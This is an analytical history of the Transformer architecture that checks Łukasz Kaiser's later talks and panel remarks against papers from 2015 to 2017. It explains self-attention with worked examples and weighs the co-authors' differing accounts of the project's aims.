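# Łukasz Kaiser's accounts of how the Transformer was invented

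## What the documents of the time say about the Transformer and Kaiser's part in it

The Transformer is a neural network design for handling sequences such as sentences. Łukasz Kaiser and seven other researchers at Google introduced it in June 2017, in a paper on machine translation. Most large language models, including those behind ChatGPT, now use some form of it. In later talks and interviews, Kaiser has given his own account of where the design came from and what it was for. That account can be checked against papers from 2015 to 2017, several of which he co-wrote.

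Kaiser came to machine learning from theoretical computer science. OpenAI's biography of him, on the page for his 2025 talk *Learning Powerful Models*, lists a master's degree from Wrocław, a doctorate from RWTH Aachen in 2008 and a tenured research post at Paris Diderot, where he worked on logic and automata theory (the study of abstract machines and what they can compute). He joined Google in late 2013, worked in its Google Brain research group, and moved to OpenAI in 2021. He was still there in October 2025 but has apparently left since. The page for Unsupervised Learning's 2026 podcast episode *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are* describes him as a former researcher at both companies. Luma's page for the debate *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers*, which GarysGuide lists for 5 May 2026, names no current employer.

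### From recurrence to self-attention

Before 2017 the usual tool for machine translation was the recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state of fixed size from step to step. Suppose an RNN has to translate "the river bank" into French. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns the first token, "the", into a vector, or list of numbers. A function called the cell combines this vector with the current state, another vector, to produce a new state and a second vector from which the network computes a probability for every possible next token. As Kaiser explained in the 2025 talk, the system doesn't use those probabilities until the network has read "bank", the last English word. It then uses them to pick a French token, feeds that token back in as the next input, updates the state and repeats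 these steps until the translation is finished.

All the network's information about the English sentence has to fit into that one state, which is the same size whether the sentence has three words or sixty. Kaiser and Sutskever pointed out in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) that a network that compresses its whole input into a single vector of fixed size cannot cope with inputs much longer than the vector's capacity. They also named attention as the remedy, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had proposed for translation in 2014. Attention lets a network weigh other items and draw information from the relevant ones. With it, the RNN can go back to any part of the English sentence each time it produces a French word, so the final state no longer has to hold everything.

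The recurrence stayed, however, so each state still depended on the one before it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a computer can turn all the tokens into vectors at once but has to work out the states one after another, and that training time grows in proportion to the length of the input. Graphics processors (GPUs) are poorly suited to such sequential work because they get their speed from doing thousands of similar calculations at the same time.

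Self-attention is attention among the items of one sequence. The Transformer uses it in place of the recurrent state. Each item gets three vectors, which the network computes from the item's current representation with weights that it learns in training. The query stands for what the item is looking for, the key for what it offers to others, and the value for the information it passes on. Stack the queries of all items into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, and let d be the length of a query or key. The output is then

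softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

In an example with invented numbers and d = 4, the word "bank" in "the river bank" has the query (2, 1, 0, 1). The Transformer multiplies this query with each word's key, number by number, and adds up the results (the dot product). It then divides each dot product by √4 = 2 to get a score. The softmax function turns the three scores into weights that sum to one by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each result by their total, 11.11.

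| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (4, 6) |

The output for "bank" is the weighted sum of the values, about (7.6, 1.5). If the first number stood for water and the second for money, "bank" would have gone in with a value leaning towards money and come out leaning heavily towards water. (In a trained network the individual numbers rarely have such tidy meanings.)

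Without the division by √d, "river" would have taken 87 per cent of the weight in this example. Dot products tend to get larger as vectors get longer, and Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) suspected in *Attention Is All You Need* that large dot products push softmax into a region where training signals almost vanish. They included a short statistical argument in a footnote.

The network puts "the", "river" and "bank" through the same calculation at the same time, in a single matrix multiplication. The drawback is that it compares every item with every other one, so n items require n² comparisons.

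Several additions turn this into a translation system. The formula ignores word order, so the designers added sine and cosine values to each token's vector to encode its position. They ran eight smaller attention calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer because a single weighted average blurs together information from different places. The full model has a six-layer encoder for the source sentence and a six-layer decoder for the translation. In the decoder, a mask sets the scores of later words to minus infinity so that each word can draw only on earlier ones. Training can process all positions at once because the correct translation is already available, but the model still generates translations one token at a time.

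### The stated reasons

Vaswani and colleagues began their case with computing time, writing that an RNN's sequential nature rules out parallel work within a single training example. This matters a good deal for long sequences, because limited memory also restricts how many examples a machine can process together. A later section, "Why Self-Attention", compares types of layer by the amount of computation, the number of steps that must happen one after another, and the longest path a signal must travel between two positions. They argued that a shorter path between two related words makes the relation easier for a network to learn.

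| Type of layer | Computation | Sequential steps | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² · d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n · d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k · n · d² | constant | logₖ(n) |

In this table, n is the length of the sequence, d is the length of the vector for each item, and the entries omit constant factors. A convolutional layer combines k neighbouring items at a time, so combining distant items takes several layers.

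Self-attention needs less computation than a recurrent layer only when n, the length of the sequence, is smaller than d, the size of the vectors. In the standard model, d was 512. Self-attention therefore needs roughly a tenth of the computation of a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, but roughly ten times as much for a text of 5,000 tokens. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) dealt with sentences, and for very long inputs it suggested letting each position attend only to nearby positions.

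The authors therefore treated quadratic growth in computation as a drawback to limit. Their list of reasons doesn't address which functions a network can compute in principle or how well it learns from little data, although the paper includes an experiment on parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) with a small training set. They mentioned one side benefit, that people might be able to interpret the attention weights. Their plans for later work included images, audio and video.

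Jakob Uszkoreit (2017), another of the eight, gave much the same reasons to a wider public in *Transformer*, a post of 31 August on Google's research blog. He used the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the…", which may end in "road" or "river". An RNN has to step through every word between "bank" and "river" before it can settle the meaning of "bank", and earlier research had found that decisions that take more steps are harder to learn. Self-attention connects the two words directly. Uszkoreit also stressed that the Transformer was well suited to GPUs and to TPUs, Google's own chips for machine learning, and wrote that it trained up to ten times faster.

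The post covers meaning in more detail than the paper. One example is a pair of sentences in which "it" refers to an animal in one and a street in the other, so French needs a different pronoun for each. The Transformer translated both correctly, but Google Translate's model of the time did not. A single hand-picked pair illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of accuracy. Uszkoreit also wrote that the team had already begun applying the design to images and video, so its ambitions beyond translation were public within three months of the paper, well before anyone had built a chatbot on the design.

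### The translation results

Researchers mostly scored translation systems with BLEU, which is based on overlap with human translations and gives better systems higher scores. Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on two standard public collections, one with about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and the other with 36 million English–French pairs. On one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, the base model took 12 hours to train and the big model took three and a half days.

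The big model scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison was 26.36, from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. Even the base model beat that, with 27.3.

The French result is less clear-cut. The abstract and the results table give the big model a score of 41.8, above the best earlier ensemble's 41.29, but the running text gives 41.0, which is below it. Either figure beats the best earlier single model, at 40.56, and "Attention Is All You Need" claimed no more than that for French. The base model scored only 38.1, below several older systems. The results support the claim about speed, since the Transformer reached competitive quality after days of training on one machine, with less computation than most rivals had needed.

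The authors also varied the design to find out which parts mattered. With one attention head instead of eight, the score on a German development set fell from 25.8 to 24.9. Replacing the sine and cosine patterns with learned position vectors made almost no difference. No variant restored recurrence, so the case against RNNs depends on comparison with other groups' published systems, which differed from the Transformer in many other ways too.

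### The contribution note and Tensor2Tensor

According to a footnote on the first page of *Attention Is All You Need*, its eight authors contributed equally and their names are in random order. The footnote also describes individual contributions. Uszkoreit proposed replacing RNNs with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea. Ashish Vaswani, with Illia Polosukhin, designed and built the first Transformer models. Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position encoding. Niki Parmar built and tuned a large number of variants. Llion Jones wrote the first codebase and worked on efficient inference and visualisations.

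Kaiser shares an entry in the note with Aidan Gomez, a University of Toronto student who did the work while at Google Brain. According to the note, the two "spent countless long days" designing parts of the Tensor2Tensor software library and implementing it. The library replaced the team's earlier code, "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research".

On this evidence, Kaiser did not originate the central idea or the attention formula. His entry is still a larger credit than "wrote the software" might suggest. In deep learning, a design often succeeds or fails on the details of training, and the note explicitly credits the new library with improving the results, though not by how much or through which changes. All eight authors had to accept the note before publication. Any of them could have objected, which makes it fairly trustworthy on who did what, and the need for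 everyone's agreement also explains why every entry is generous.

Tensor2Tensor was open-source, and the code for the paper's experiments was released with it. Uszkoreit's blog post said readers could train their own Transformer with a few commands. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes Tensor2Tensor as a collection of models and datasets, mainly from Google Brain, that ran on ordinary processors, GPUs and TPUs. The collection included recurrent and convolutional networks as well as the Transformer. The survey lists it as deprecated, and *YANMTT* (2021), a paper on a rival toolkit, says this was because development had shifted to a newer library, Trax, which Kaiser also co-wrote.

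### Kaiser's own research, 2015 to 2017

The contribution note covers what Kaiser did on the team. His other papers from those years are better evidence of what he wanted from a neural network.

Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever, both then at Google Brain, posted *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* in November 2015. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI soon afterwards. They asked whether a network could learn an algorithm from examples and then apply it to inputs much longer than any it had trained on. A design called the Neural Turing Machine could in theory learn any algorithm, but it worked through a long chain of steps, which made it hard to train and impossible to run in parallel.

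Their alternative, the Neural GPU, writes the whole input into its memory at the start. At every step it updates all of that memory, each cell according to its neighbours, and it takes as many steps as the input has symbols. Memory grows with the length n of the input, and total work grows with n². An RNN that reads each symbol once has a fixed memory and does work proportional to n. Kaiser and Sutskever chose multiplication of long binary numbers as a main test because no known method could do it in time proportional to the length of the input. To explain why their network could manage it, they used an argument from Kaiser's former field about cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that update together. A known algorithm lets such a grid multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of parallel steps proportional to n.

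After training on numbers of up to 20 bits, the best Neural GPU made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. An RNN with attention, which had about seven times as many parameters, could not learn 20-bit multiplication. On addition, which is easier, it got 73 per cent of 25-bit cases right and none at 100 bits. But the authors trained 729 versions of the Neural GPU for each result, with different settings and random starting points, and usually only a few of them worked at 2,000 bits. A follow-up, *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), found that larger versions generalised better, but it still described methods for learning algorithms that generalise perfectly as something to be desired.

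In their 2015 paper, two years before the Transformer, Kaiser and Sutskever explicitly aimed for both computational power and parallel processing. They also listed soft attention, which spreads weight over the whole memory, among the faults of the Neural Turing Machine, because going through all of memory at every step took too much computation. The Transformer, though, uses soft attention in every layer.

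Kaiser continued this line of work the following year with Samy Bengio, also of Google Brain. *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?* (Kaiser and Bengio, 2016) gave the name "active memory" to mechanisms that operate on all of a memory in parallel and uniformly, whereas attention focuses on selected parts. Active memory had done better than attention on algorithmic tasks and in image processing, but worse on most language tasks, especially translation. Kaiser and Bengio tried to explain why, and built an extended version that matched existing attention models on translation and generalised better to longer sentences. They also discussed cases where attention might be the better choice.

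Kaiser and Bengio's motive was parallel processing. In October 2016 they asked whether translation could do without attention. Eight months later Kaiser co-wrote a paper on a model that took almost the opposite approach, keeping attention and dropping recurrence and convolution. But a self-attention layer also updates every position at once, as Kaiser and Bengio had wanted active memory to do. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged the link in their background section, which opens with the goal of reducing sequential computation and cites the Extended Neural GPU, from Kaiser and Bengio's paper, as its first example.

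The third project, *One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017), came out in the same month as the Transformer. It addressed the problem that every new task seemed to need its own architecture and a long period of tuning. Kaiser and his colleagues trained one network on image classification, image captioning, speech recognition, parsing and several translation tasks at the same time, and it gave good results on a number of them. Joint training greatly improved results on tasks with little data and only slightly worsened them on tasks with plenty.

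"One Model To Learn Them All" lists Kaiser first and includes all of the Transformer's eight authors except Polosukhin. Its stated aim is one model for many kinds of data, and the abstract presents the benefit to tasks with little data as a finding, not as the purpose. The model mixes convolutional layers, attention and sparsely gated layers (which switch on only some of their parts for a given input), and Kaiser and colleagues reported that each of these was crucial for some of the tasks. "Attention Is All You Need", published by largely the same people in the same month, June 2017, dispensed with convolutions for the narrower problem of translation. It would be hard to argue from these two papers that Kaiser, or the group, already saw the Transformer as the one design for everything.

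Some of these documents are better evidence of intention than others. The papers of 2015 and 2016 state aims that Kaiser held before the Transformer existed, so its success cannot have influenced them. *Attention Is All You Need* also gives its reasons before the design became famous, but after the experiments had produced good results, and a list of reasons written at that point tends to keep the arguments that the experiments supported. Research papers seldom record conversations, doubts or abandoned aims. The contribution note records that Uszkoreit proposed self-attention, but not when he did so or who objected, and it doesn't indicate how Kaiser came to join the effort after spending a year on an alternative to attention.

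## What Kaiser and the co-authors said in 2024

Seven of the eight authors appeared on stage together for the first time on 20 March 2024, at the chip maker NVIDIA's GTC conference in San Jose. NVIDIA (2024) had announced all eight, but Niki Parmar was unable to attend, VentureBeat reported that day. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, hosted and opened by asking what problem had led them to the Transformer. They gave several different answers.

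NVIDIA's official session page, *Transforming AI* (2024), has a recording of the conversation but no transcript. News reports by NVIDIA and VentureBeat quote a few sentences in English. The fullest text is a Chinese translation on the Taiwanese news site BlockTempo, which came through two other Chinese-language outlets. The translation is loose, and some of its speaker labels are wrong.

The Financial Times interviewed seven of the Transformer paper's eight authors in 2023. Its reporter publicly thanked every author except Kaiser, so the article probably doesn't include his account. Steven Levy's March 2024 feature in Wired also told the group's story, but this report does not draw on it.

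### The answers on stage

In BlockTempo's text, Illia Polosukhin answers first. He says he wanted to release models that could really read search results, which might mean a pile of documents. An RNN was too slow because it read the text word by word, even with attention added.

Polosukhin gave more detail in his own interview. According to the automatic summary on Recall's *Illia Polosukhin On Inventing The Tech Behind Generative AI At Google*, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed using attention for question answering rather than translation, by reading a whole document in parallel, and Polosukhin quickly built a prototype. The 2017 contribution note also credits Uszkoreit with the proposal but doesn't specify the task, and it lists Ashish Vaswani before Polosukhin as builders of the first models.

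Uszkoreit answered at GTC that Google was producing training data much faster than it could train its most advanced networks on it. Simple feed-forward networks, which have no recurrent state and took short runs of neighbouring words as input, usually beat the advanced ones because they got through far more examples in the same time, even though they learned less from each. On this account, Google lacked a network that was about as quick to train as the simple ones and at least as capable as an RNN.

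Noam Shazeer said he had noticed by about 2015 that language models became more intelligent as they grew. The task was simply to predict the next token, and he thought the obvious step was to scale it up, but doing so with RNNs was miserable. When he overheard colleagues discussing replacing RNNs with convolutions or attention, he was enthusiastic. He compared RNNs to steam engines and the Transformer to internal combustion. He said in NVIDIA's report that the industrial revolution could have run on steam, but "it would just have been a pain".

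Interviewers tend to give Shazeer a larger role than he claimed on stage at GTC. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dwarkesh introduces him as the inventor or co-inventor of all the main architectures and techniques behind modern language models, including the Transformer. Shazeer said at GTC that the others were already discussing how to get rid of RNNs when he came along.

Vaswani drew on his time as a graduate student in machine translation. He had concluded that there was no point in studying complicated rules of language, because gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights little by little to reduce its errors) would learn them better than he could. He also thought that general designs that scale would work best in the end. In his Stanford CS25 lecture, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Transformer*, he was reacting against systems like one from 2009, which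 had separate stages for matching up words, extracting phrases and scoring the combinations, and used a neural network only to rescore the output at the end.

Vaswani also said at GTC that he had learned from Shazeer that matrix multiplication was a good idea. According to the lecture, researchers already had several formulas for attention, and the team picked the dot product largely because a computer can calculate it as a matrix multiplication, for which GPUs already had very fast routines.

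Huang then asked again what problem they had been trying to solve, and Kaiser said it was machine translation. He recalled how hard translation had been a few years earlier, when people had to collect data and might still get a barely correct result. He said newer models learned to translate by themselves.

Kaiser seems to have said much the same years before. VoiceTube hosts a talk on Tensor2Tensor by a speaker who is almost certainly Kaiser. The speaker says, "The thing why I started it, was machine translation", and mentions working with the Google Translate team on its launch of neural networks two years earlier. Google began that launch in late 2016, so the talk dates from about 2018.

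A colleague on stage thought Kaiser was being too modest. The colleague said Kaiser's goal had been to train on all the academic datasets, whether they went from images to text, text to images, audio to text or text to text. The people building Tensor2Tensor had wanted to scale up autoregressive training for images and audio as well as language. In this kind of training, a model learns to predict each item from the ones before it.

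BlockTempo attributes this reply to Llion Jones, but it more likely came from Aidan Gomez. Gomez built Tensor2Tensor with Kaiser, whereas Jones had written the code it replaced. NVIDIA also quotes Gomez on the ambition to handle every type of data: "That North Star, it was there on day zero". BlockTempo attributes no such line to Gomez, but the disputed reply includes a similar remark that everything was there very early on.

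### Where the motives agree and where they compete

Most of these motives concern speed. Polosukhin wanted to get through documents quickly, Uszkoreit wanted to train on more data, Shazeer wanted larger models, and Vaswani wanted a general design that suited the hardware. A network that processes a whole sequence at once helps with all four, so the co-authors didn't have to agree on a purpose before starting work. "Attention Is All You Need" also began its case for the design with speed in 2017.

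The Transformer trains quickly, but it still writes one token at a time. It therefore suited Uszkoreit's need better than it would suit a product that had to write long answers quickly.

The accounts differ on what this speed was for. Kaiser said it was for translation, Polosukhin for search, and Shazeer for large-scale next-token prediction, while Gomez spoke of every kind of data. Eight people can have different reasons for joining the same project. Shazeer was describing why he joined, since he said others had already thought of replacing RNNs. His belief in scale may have influenced his contributions to the design, but it can't explain where the proposal came from.

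Kaiser and his colleague disagreed more directly, because both were describing Kaiser's aim. Evidence from 2017 supports each account. Kaiser led "One Model To Learn Them All", and several of its tasks match the colleague's list. But that was a separate paper about a different network. The colleague may have conflated two projects that mostly the same people worked on in the same months.

Kaiser's answer is the less flattering one, which counts in its favour. By 2024 the Transformer had spread to images, audio and biology, and NVIDIA had invited its designers to celebrate that. It would have been easy to claim that they had planned it all. But Kaiser was giving a quick reply to a host, and "machine translation" doesn't explain why attention was the right tool for that task. Kaiser doesn't mention computational power, the explanation he emphasised from 2025, in any of these reports of the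 panel.

In the passage under Jones's name, the speaker who claimed wider aims also admits that the team had not predicted how well the Transformer would work on images. Gomez told VentureBeat after the panel that it would be "really sad" if the design was the best that researchers could do, and that he had thought so since the day after the team submitted the paper. The team could still have had an ambition to process every kind of data "on day zero", but a conviction that the Transformer would be the design to do it is much harder to reconcile with Gomez's remarks.

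### How the convolutions went

According to NVIDIA's report, Jones said the team had recently started "throwing bits of the model away" to see how much worse it would get. Researchers call this an ablation, and they normally expect the score to drop by an amount that shows how much the missing part contributed. Instead, Jones said, "to our surprise it started getting better". According to BlockTempo's text, the discarded parts included all the convolutions, and the experience gave Jones the idea for the paper's title.

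Vaswani said the team had begun with a very basic framework, added convolutions and later taken them out. In the Stanford lecture he explained that convolutions had looked promising because they run quickly on GPUs and other groups were using them in translation systems that beat Google's RNN-based one.

In theory, attention was better at linking distant words, but the decision to combine words using only attention seems to have come from trial and error. The 2017 paper's tests of design variants don't include a version with convolutions put back, so there is no published figure for the improvement Jones remembered. The improvement may also have depended on the task, since "One Model To Learn Them All" still needed convolutions for some of its tasks.

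### How far to trust the panel's wording

Some of BlockTempo's errors are easy to catch. In its text, Shazeer says a single computing operation costs about 10 to 18 dollars. He then talks of a trillion operations per token and a price of one dollar per million tokens, which makes 10¹² × 10⁶ = 10¹⁸ operations for a dollar, so he must have said ten to the minus eighteen dollars. When Huang asks who thought of the name "Transformer", Shazeer seems to reply that he had considered other names, such as "Yaakov". Yaakov is the Hebrew form of Jakob, Uszkoreit's first name, so Shazeer was more likely crediting Uszkoreit.

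The speaker labels go wrong where several people talk in quick succession. BlockTempo attributes to Gomez a description of a laboratory in Palo Alto with robots, people in lab coats and work on mRNA vaccines. Gomez runs Cohere, which supplies language models to businesses. The description fits Uszkoreit's company, Inceptive, which designs RNA molecules. The long passage just before this, under Jones's name, switches halfway through from Tensor2Tensor to making proteins inside cells, so it probably combines two or three speakers.

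The laboratory passage ends with the remark that the original idea was simply translation. If Uszkoreit said this, then the person who proposed self-attention agreed with Kaiser. But Huang makes the same remark at the start of his next question, and the translator may have split Huang's sentence and attributed the first half to the previous speaker, so the remark is not safe to count as a second author's testimony.

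The speaker labels are well supported for the lines that reporters quoted in English. NVIDIA confirms that Shazeer made the remark about the steam engine and Jones the one about discarded parts, and both English reports confirm that it was Gomez who wished for something better than the Transformer. The "machine translation" remark also seems to be Kaiser's. Neither English report includes it, but the colleague who objected to it called him Łukasz and repeated what he had said.

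*Lessons from Lukasz Kaiser* (Buteau, 2026), a profile made up of short quotations, gives a more polished version of Kaiser's answer. It quotes him as saying on this panel that the authors saw attention "primarily as an efficiency improvement for machine translation". This would be important evidence if genuine, but the quotation does not appear in BlockTempo's text, and Buteau's source link leads only to the conference's general page. The profile also credits Kaiser with a remark about the search for "something better" that closely resembles one by Gomez, and attributes to the 2017 paper a line about dropping "complex architectural baggage", a phrase the paper does not contain.

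The BlockTempo quotation can't be used as evidence of what Kaiser thought, because it has no traceable source and other entries in the profile look like paraphrases in quotation marks. He may still have said something similar, since BlockTempo's text is too loose to rule that out.

### The original goal

The faulty labels matter most for a passage about the project's failure to meet its original goal. Polosukhin had complained that a model may use a trillion parameters to add two and two, and the panel was discussing how to match computation to the difficulty of a problem. BlockTempo then attributes to Kaiser the statement that the group did not achieve what it first set out to do. The speaker said they had started the project to model how text or code develops through repeated editing, not just to generate it in a straight line, which would let people take part in the process and give feedback.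 The speaker compared this with diffusion models, which refine an image over many steps, and said that the group's own models could not yet do the same.

Vaswani described a very similar goal in the Stanford lecture. The team wanted a model that would read the German sentence all at once, output all the words of the translation in parallel, and then refine them over several rounds. He asked, "Instead of decoding in time, can you decode it in height?"

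Writing in parallel failed, and Vaswani explained why. Each word that a model picks limits what can sensibly come next. Suppose a system translating "thank you" into German rates "vielen Dank" and "danke schön" as equally good. If it writes from left to right and picks "vielen", it can then pick "Dank" to match. If it picks both words at once and independently, half of its attempts will be mixtures such as "vielen schön". Later rounds could in principle fix these errors, but the model would have to learn which words to settle first. Vaswani said that this was very hard to learn and that a fixed left-to-right order was much easier. The team went back to the usual encoder and decoder but kept parallel reading, the half of the plan that had worked.

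This similarity makes Vaswani at least as plausible a source for the GTC passage as Kaiser. But the idea also fits Kaiser's earlier work, since his 2015 Neural GPU rewrote its entire memory at every step until it produced an answer. The attribution remains uncertain without a reliable English transcript.

There is better evidence for the goal itself, because Vaswani's lecture supports it independently of the panel. The conclusion of the 2017 paper also lists making generation less sequential as a research goal, but it presents this as future work and doesn't mention a failed attempt. The two later accounts differ in emphasis. In the lecture, Vaswani presented repeated refinement as a way to generate text faster, while the speaker at GTC valued revision for its own sake, as something closer to how people write. Neither account is specific to translation, but Vaswani used a German sentence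 to explain his.

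## How Kaiser explained the design in talks and interviews of 2025 and 2026

Eighteen months after the GTC panel, Kaiser gave a much longer answer in *Learning Powerful Models*, a talk that OpenAI posted on its events site on 8 October 2025. He mentioned translation only as an example. He presented the history of language models, from RNNs to the Transformer to the reasoning models he worked on at OpenAI, as a series of answers to the question of whether machines can learn from less data. He warned that this scheme was simple and therefore "not fully true".

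### Powerful models and learnable models

Kaiser began with a robotics professor at Berkeley who has long used a slide to ask where our self-driving cars are. Kaiser had taken a driverless car in San Francisco and wanted to laugh, until he realised it couldn't have driven him over the bridge to Berkeley. A person with that much practice in San Francisco could drive anywhere in California. He thinks AI has the same problem in science. A model can learn from 100,000 old examples in programming contests, but a mathematician may have only three or four papers on the objects that matter.

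Kaiser answered that learning from less data takes a computationally more powerful model, meaning one that can use more memory and computation as its input grows. People must also be able to train the model from data in practice. He borrowed a picture from Ilya Sutskever, his co-author in 2015, with one circle for powerful models and another for models that train well. Some researchers once thought the circles did not overlap, and had theorems to support this view. On this view, a powerful model would either memorise its training data or be almost impossible to train.

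Kaiser dated the first overlap between powerful models and learnable ones to 2014, when Sutskever and colleagues trained deep RNNs to translate. Some people then wondered whether the RNN was the last model anyone would need. Kaiser said that progress since then has consisted of making more powerful models learnable, and that the Transformer was the next such model.

### The snail

To compare the designs, Kaiser asked the audience to imagine an RNN as a snail crawling along a row of words. The snail carries a fixed quantity of numbers in its belly, and at each word it does a fixed amount of work, changes some of those numbers and moves on. As the number of words, n, increases, its memory stays constant and its computation grows in proportion to n.

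Theorists don't consider a machine that reads its input once with a fixed memory very powerful. It is in effect a finite automaton, a basic object in Kaiser's former field. For instance, it can't repeat back arbitrarily long lists of random digits, because beyond some length there are more possible lists than possible memory states.

The Transformer is like a snail that carries every word on its shell, because it keeps all the previous words and can look back at them before it produces the next. If each vector has 512 numbers, the RNN's state holds 512 numbers after either 50 or 5,000 words, whereas one layer of the Transformer holds 25,600 after 50 words and 2.56 million after 5,000. If each word looks at itself and everything before it, 50 words require 1,275 comparisons and 5,000 words about 12.5 million, so computation grows with the square of the number of words.

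This extra work would be impractical if it had to happen in order, but the Transformer has no recurrent state, so it can handle all n words at once in training. Kaiser added that the lack of recurrence makes the Transformer easier to train in some ways than an RNN, whose cell took researchers several attempts to get right. Both architectures can start from random weights and learn from any text.

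| Model | Memory | Computation | Parallel work | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | constant | n | little | any text, from random weights |
| Transformer | n | n² | all positions at once, in training | any text, from random weights |
| Reasoning model | length of its chain of thought | square of that length | little | checkable answers, from a pretrained model |

Kaiser's comparison leaves out one advantage of an RNN. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps cups a thousand times. An RNN can track the ball by updating its position after each swap, which takes hardly any memory. A six-layer Transformer that must answer immediately has only six rounds of attention, however many swaps there are. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that such a parallel design cannot solve some problems that an RNN can, assuming that some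 calculations can't be reduced to a fixed number of parallel steps. So the Transformer has more memory and total computation than an RNN, but fewer steps that build on each other.

### From Transformers to reasoning models

The next stage of Kaiser's story partly makes up for this, though he didn't say so. Making Transformers bigger had not reduced their need for data by much. Early scaling research suggested that it might, but a later correction showed that training data has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At some point between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models solved about 35 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. By the trend at the time, Kaiser said, reaching 60 per cent would have taken hundreds of trillions of parameters, and the internet doesn't hold enough text to train such a model.

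A reasoning model is usually still a Transformer, but it writes a "chain of thought" before it answers. In Kaiser's image, the snail now stops and grows inside its shell for any length of time. The model can also use tools. To give the opening hours of the San Francisco zoo, an ordinary Transformer must have memorised them, and they may have changed. A reasoning model can learn from a few examples to look them up, and then do the same for any zoo. This is the clearest case in the talk for a link between power and data, because one procedure replaces thousands of facts.

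The model writes its chain of thought one token at a time, so most of the work can't be done in parallel. Choosing a word is also a discrete step, which ordinary gradient descent can't handle, so OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward chains that led to correct answers. In October 2025, Kaiser considered the main remaining obstacle to be the need for checkable answers. He asked whether ChatGPT could go to a bar and tell a joke that suited the people there.

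Kaiser cited scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, as evidence that reasoning models can learn from little data. GPT-4 scored about 13 per cent, OpenAI's first reasoning models scored 56 and then 83, and those of late 2025 scored more than 90. But Kaiser acknowledged that these models had already trained on much of the internet, so the scores show only that a model with this training can learn to reason from little additional data.

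### Attention before the Transformer

In the talk, Kaiser called attention "the big new invention of the transformer", but it predated the Transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had added it to an RNN for translation in 2014, and Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it had become an integral part of the best sequence models. Self-attention, too, had already been used for reading comprehension and summarisation. Vaswani and colleagues claimed only that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first model of its kind to rely on self-attention alone, without recurrence or convolution. They also cited a few earlier models that used attention without an RNN. One of these, from a 2016 paper that Jakob Uszkoreit co-wrote, predicted whether one sentence follows from another.

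Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of RNNs, claims that his "fast weight programmer" of 1991 was already a Transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. The main reply is that the 1991 system had no softmax and added everything into a memory of fixed size, so it could not look back at each word separately.

Kaiser was probably simplifying for a general audience, since he knew this history well and had himself named attention in 2015 as the remedy for an RNN's fixed memory. But the simplification exaggerates the Transformer's advance, because the RNN in his talk has no attention. An RNN with attention can look back at every source word, so its memory grows with the length of the source sentence, and its computation grows with the product of the lengths of the source sentence and its translation. Much of the increase in power that Kaiser credits to the Transformer had therefore happened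 by the end of 2014. The Transformer extended the look back to the words it had already written, and made the whole process parallel.

### The parsing experiment

Kaiser cited the 2017 paper's parsing experiment as scientific evidence that Transformers learn from less data. He said Transformers beat RNNs "by a lot" in that experiment. Vaswani and colleagues ran it to see whether their design would work beyond translation. They noted that RNNs of the general type used for translation had not matched the best parsers when training data was scarce.

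The team trained a four-layer Transformer with vectors of 1,024 numbers on about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, which linguists had annotated by hand. A second version also learned from about 17 million sentences that existing parsers had annotated. The team adjusted only a few settings for the new task. The score, F1, combines the share of a parser's phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases it finds.

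The paper compared these models with several built on RNNs. Oriol Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues had treated parsing as translation in *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (2014), using an RNN with attention. Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues (2015) trained a similar network on several tasks at once. Chris Dyer and colleagues (2016) designed a "recurrent neural network grammar", which builds a sentence's tree piece by piece. One version parses a given sentence directly, and the other is generative and models the sentence and its tree together.

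| Parser | Training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RNN with attention | hand-annotated sentences only | 88.3 |
| Transformer | hand-annotated sentences only | 91.3 |
| RNN grammar, direct version | hand-annotated sentences only | 91.7 |
| RNN with attention | with machine-annotated sentences | 92.1 |
| Transformer | with machine-annotated sentences | 92.7 |
| RNN with attention | several tasks | 93.0 |
| RNN grammar, generative version | listed separately as generative | 93.3 |

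Against the closest equivalent, the RNN with attention, Kaiser's claim holds up. With only the small collection, the Transformer was 3 points ahead and made about a quarter fewer errors. With millions of extra sentences, its lead shrank to 0.6. An advantage that is largest when data is scarce is just what he would predict. (Training methods had also improved between 2014 and 2017, so the design may not deserve all the credit.)

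"By a lot" is wrong if the comparison is with RNNs in general. The RNN grammar did slightly better than the Transformer on the same small collection, and its generative version had the highest score in the comparison. However, the RNN grammar had the structure of trees built in, which the Transformer had to learn.

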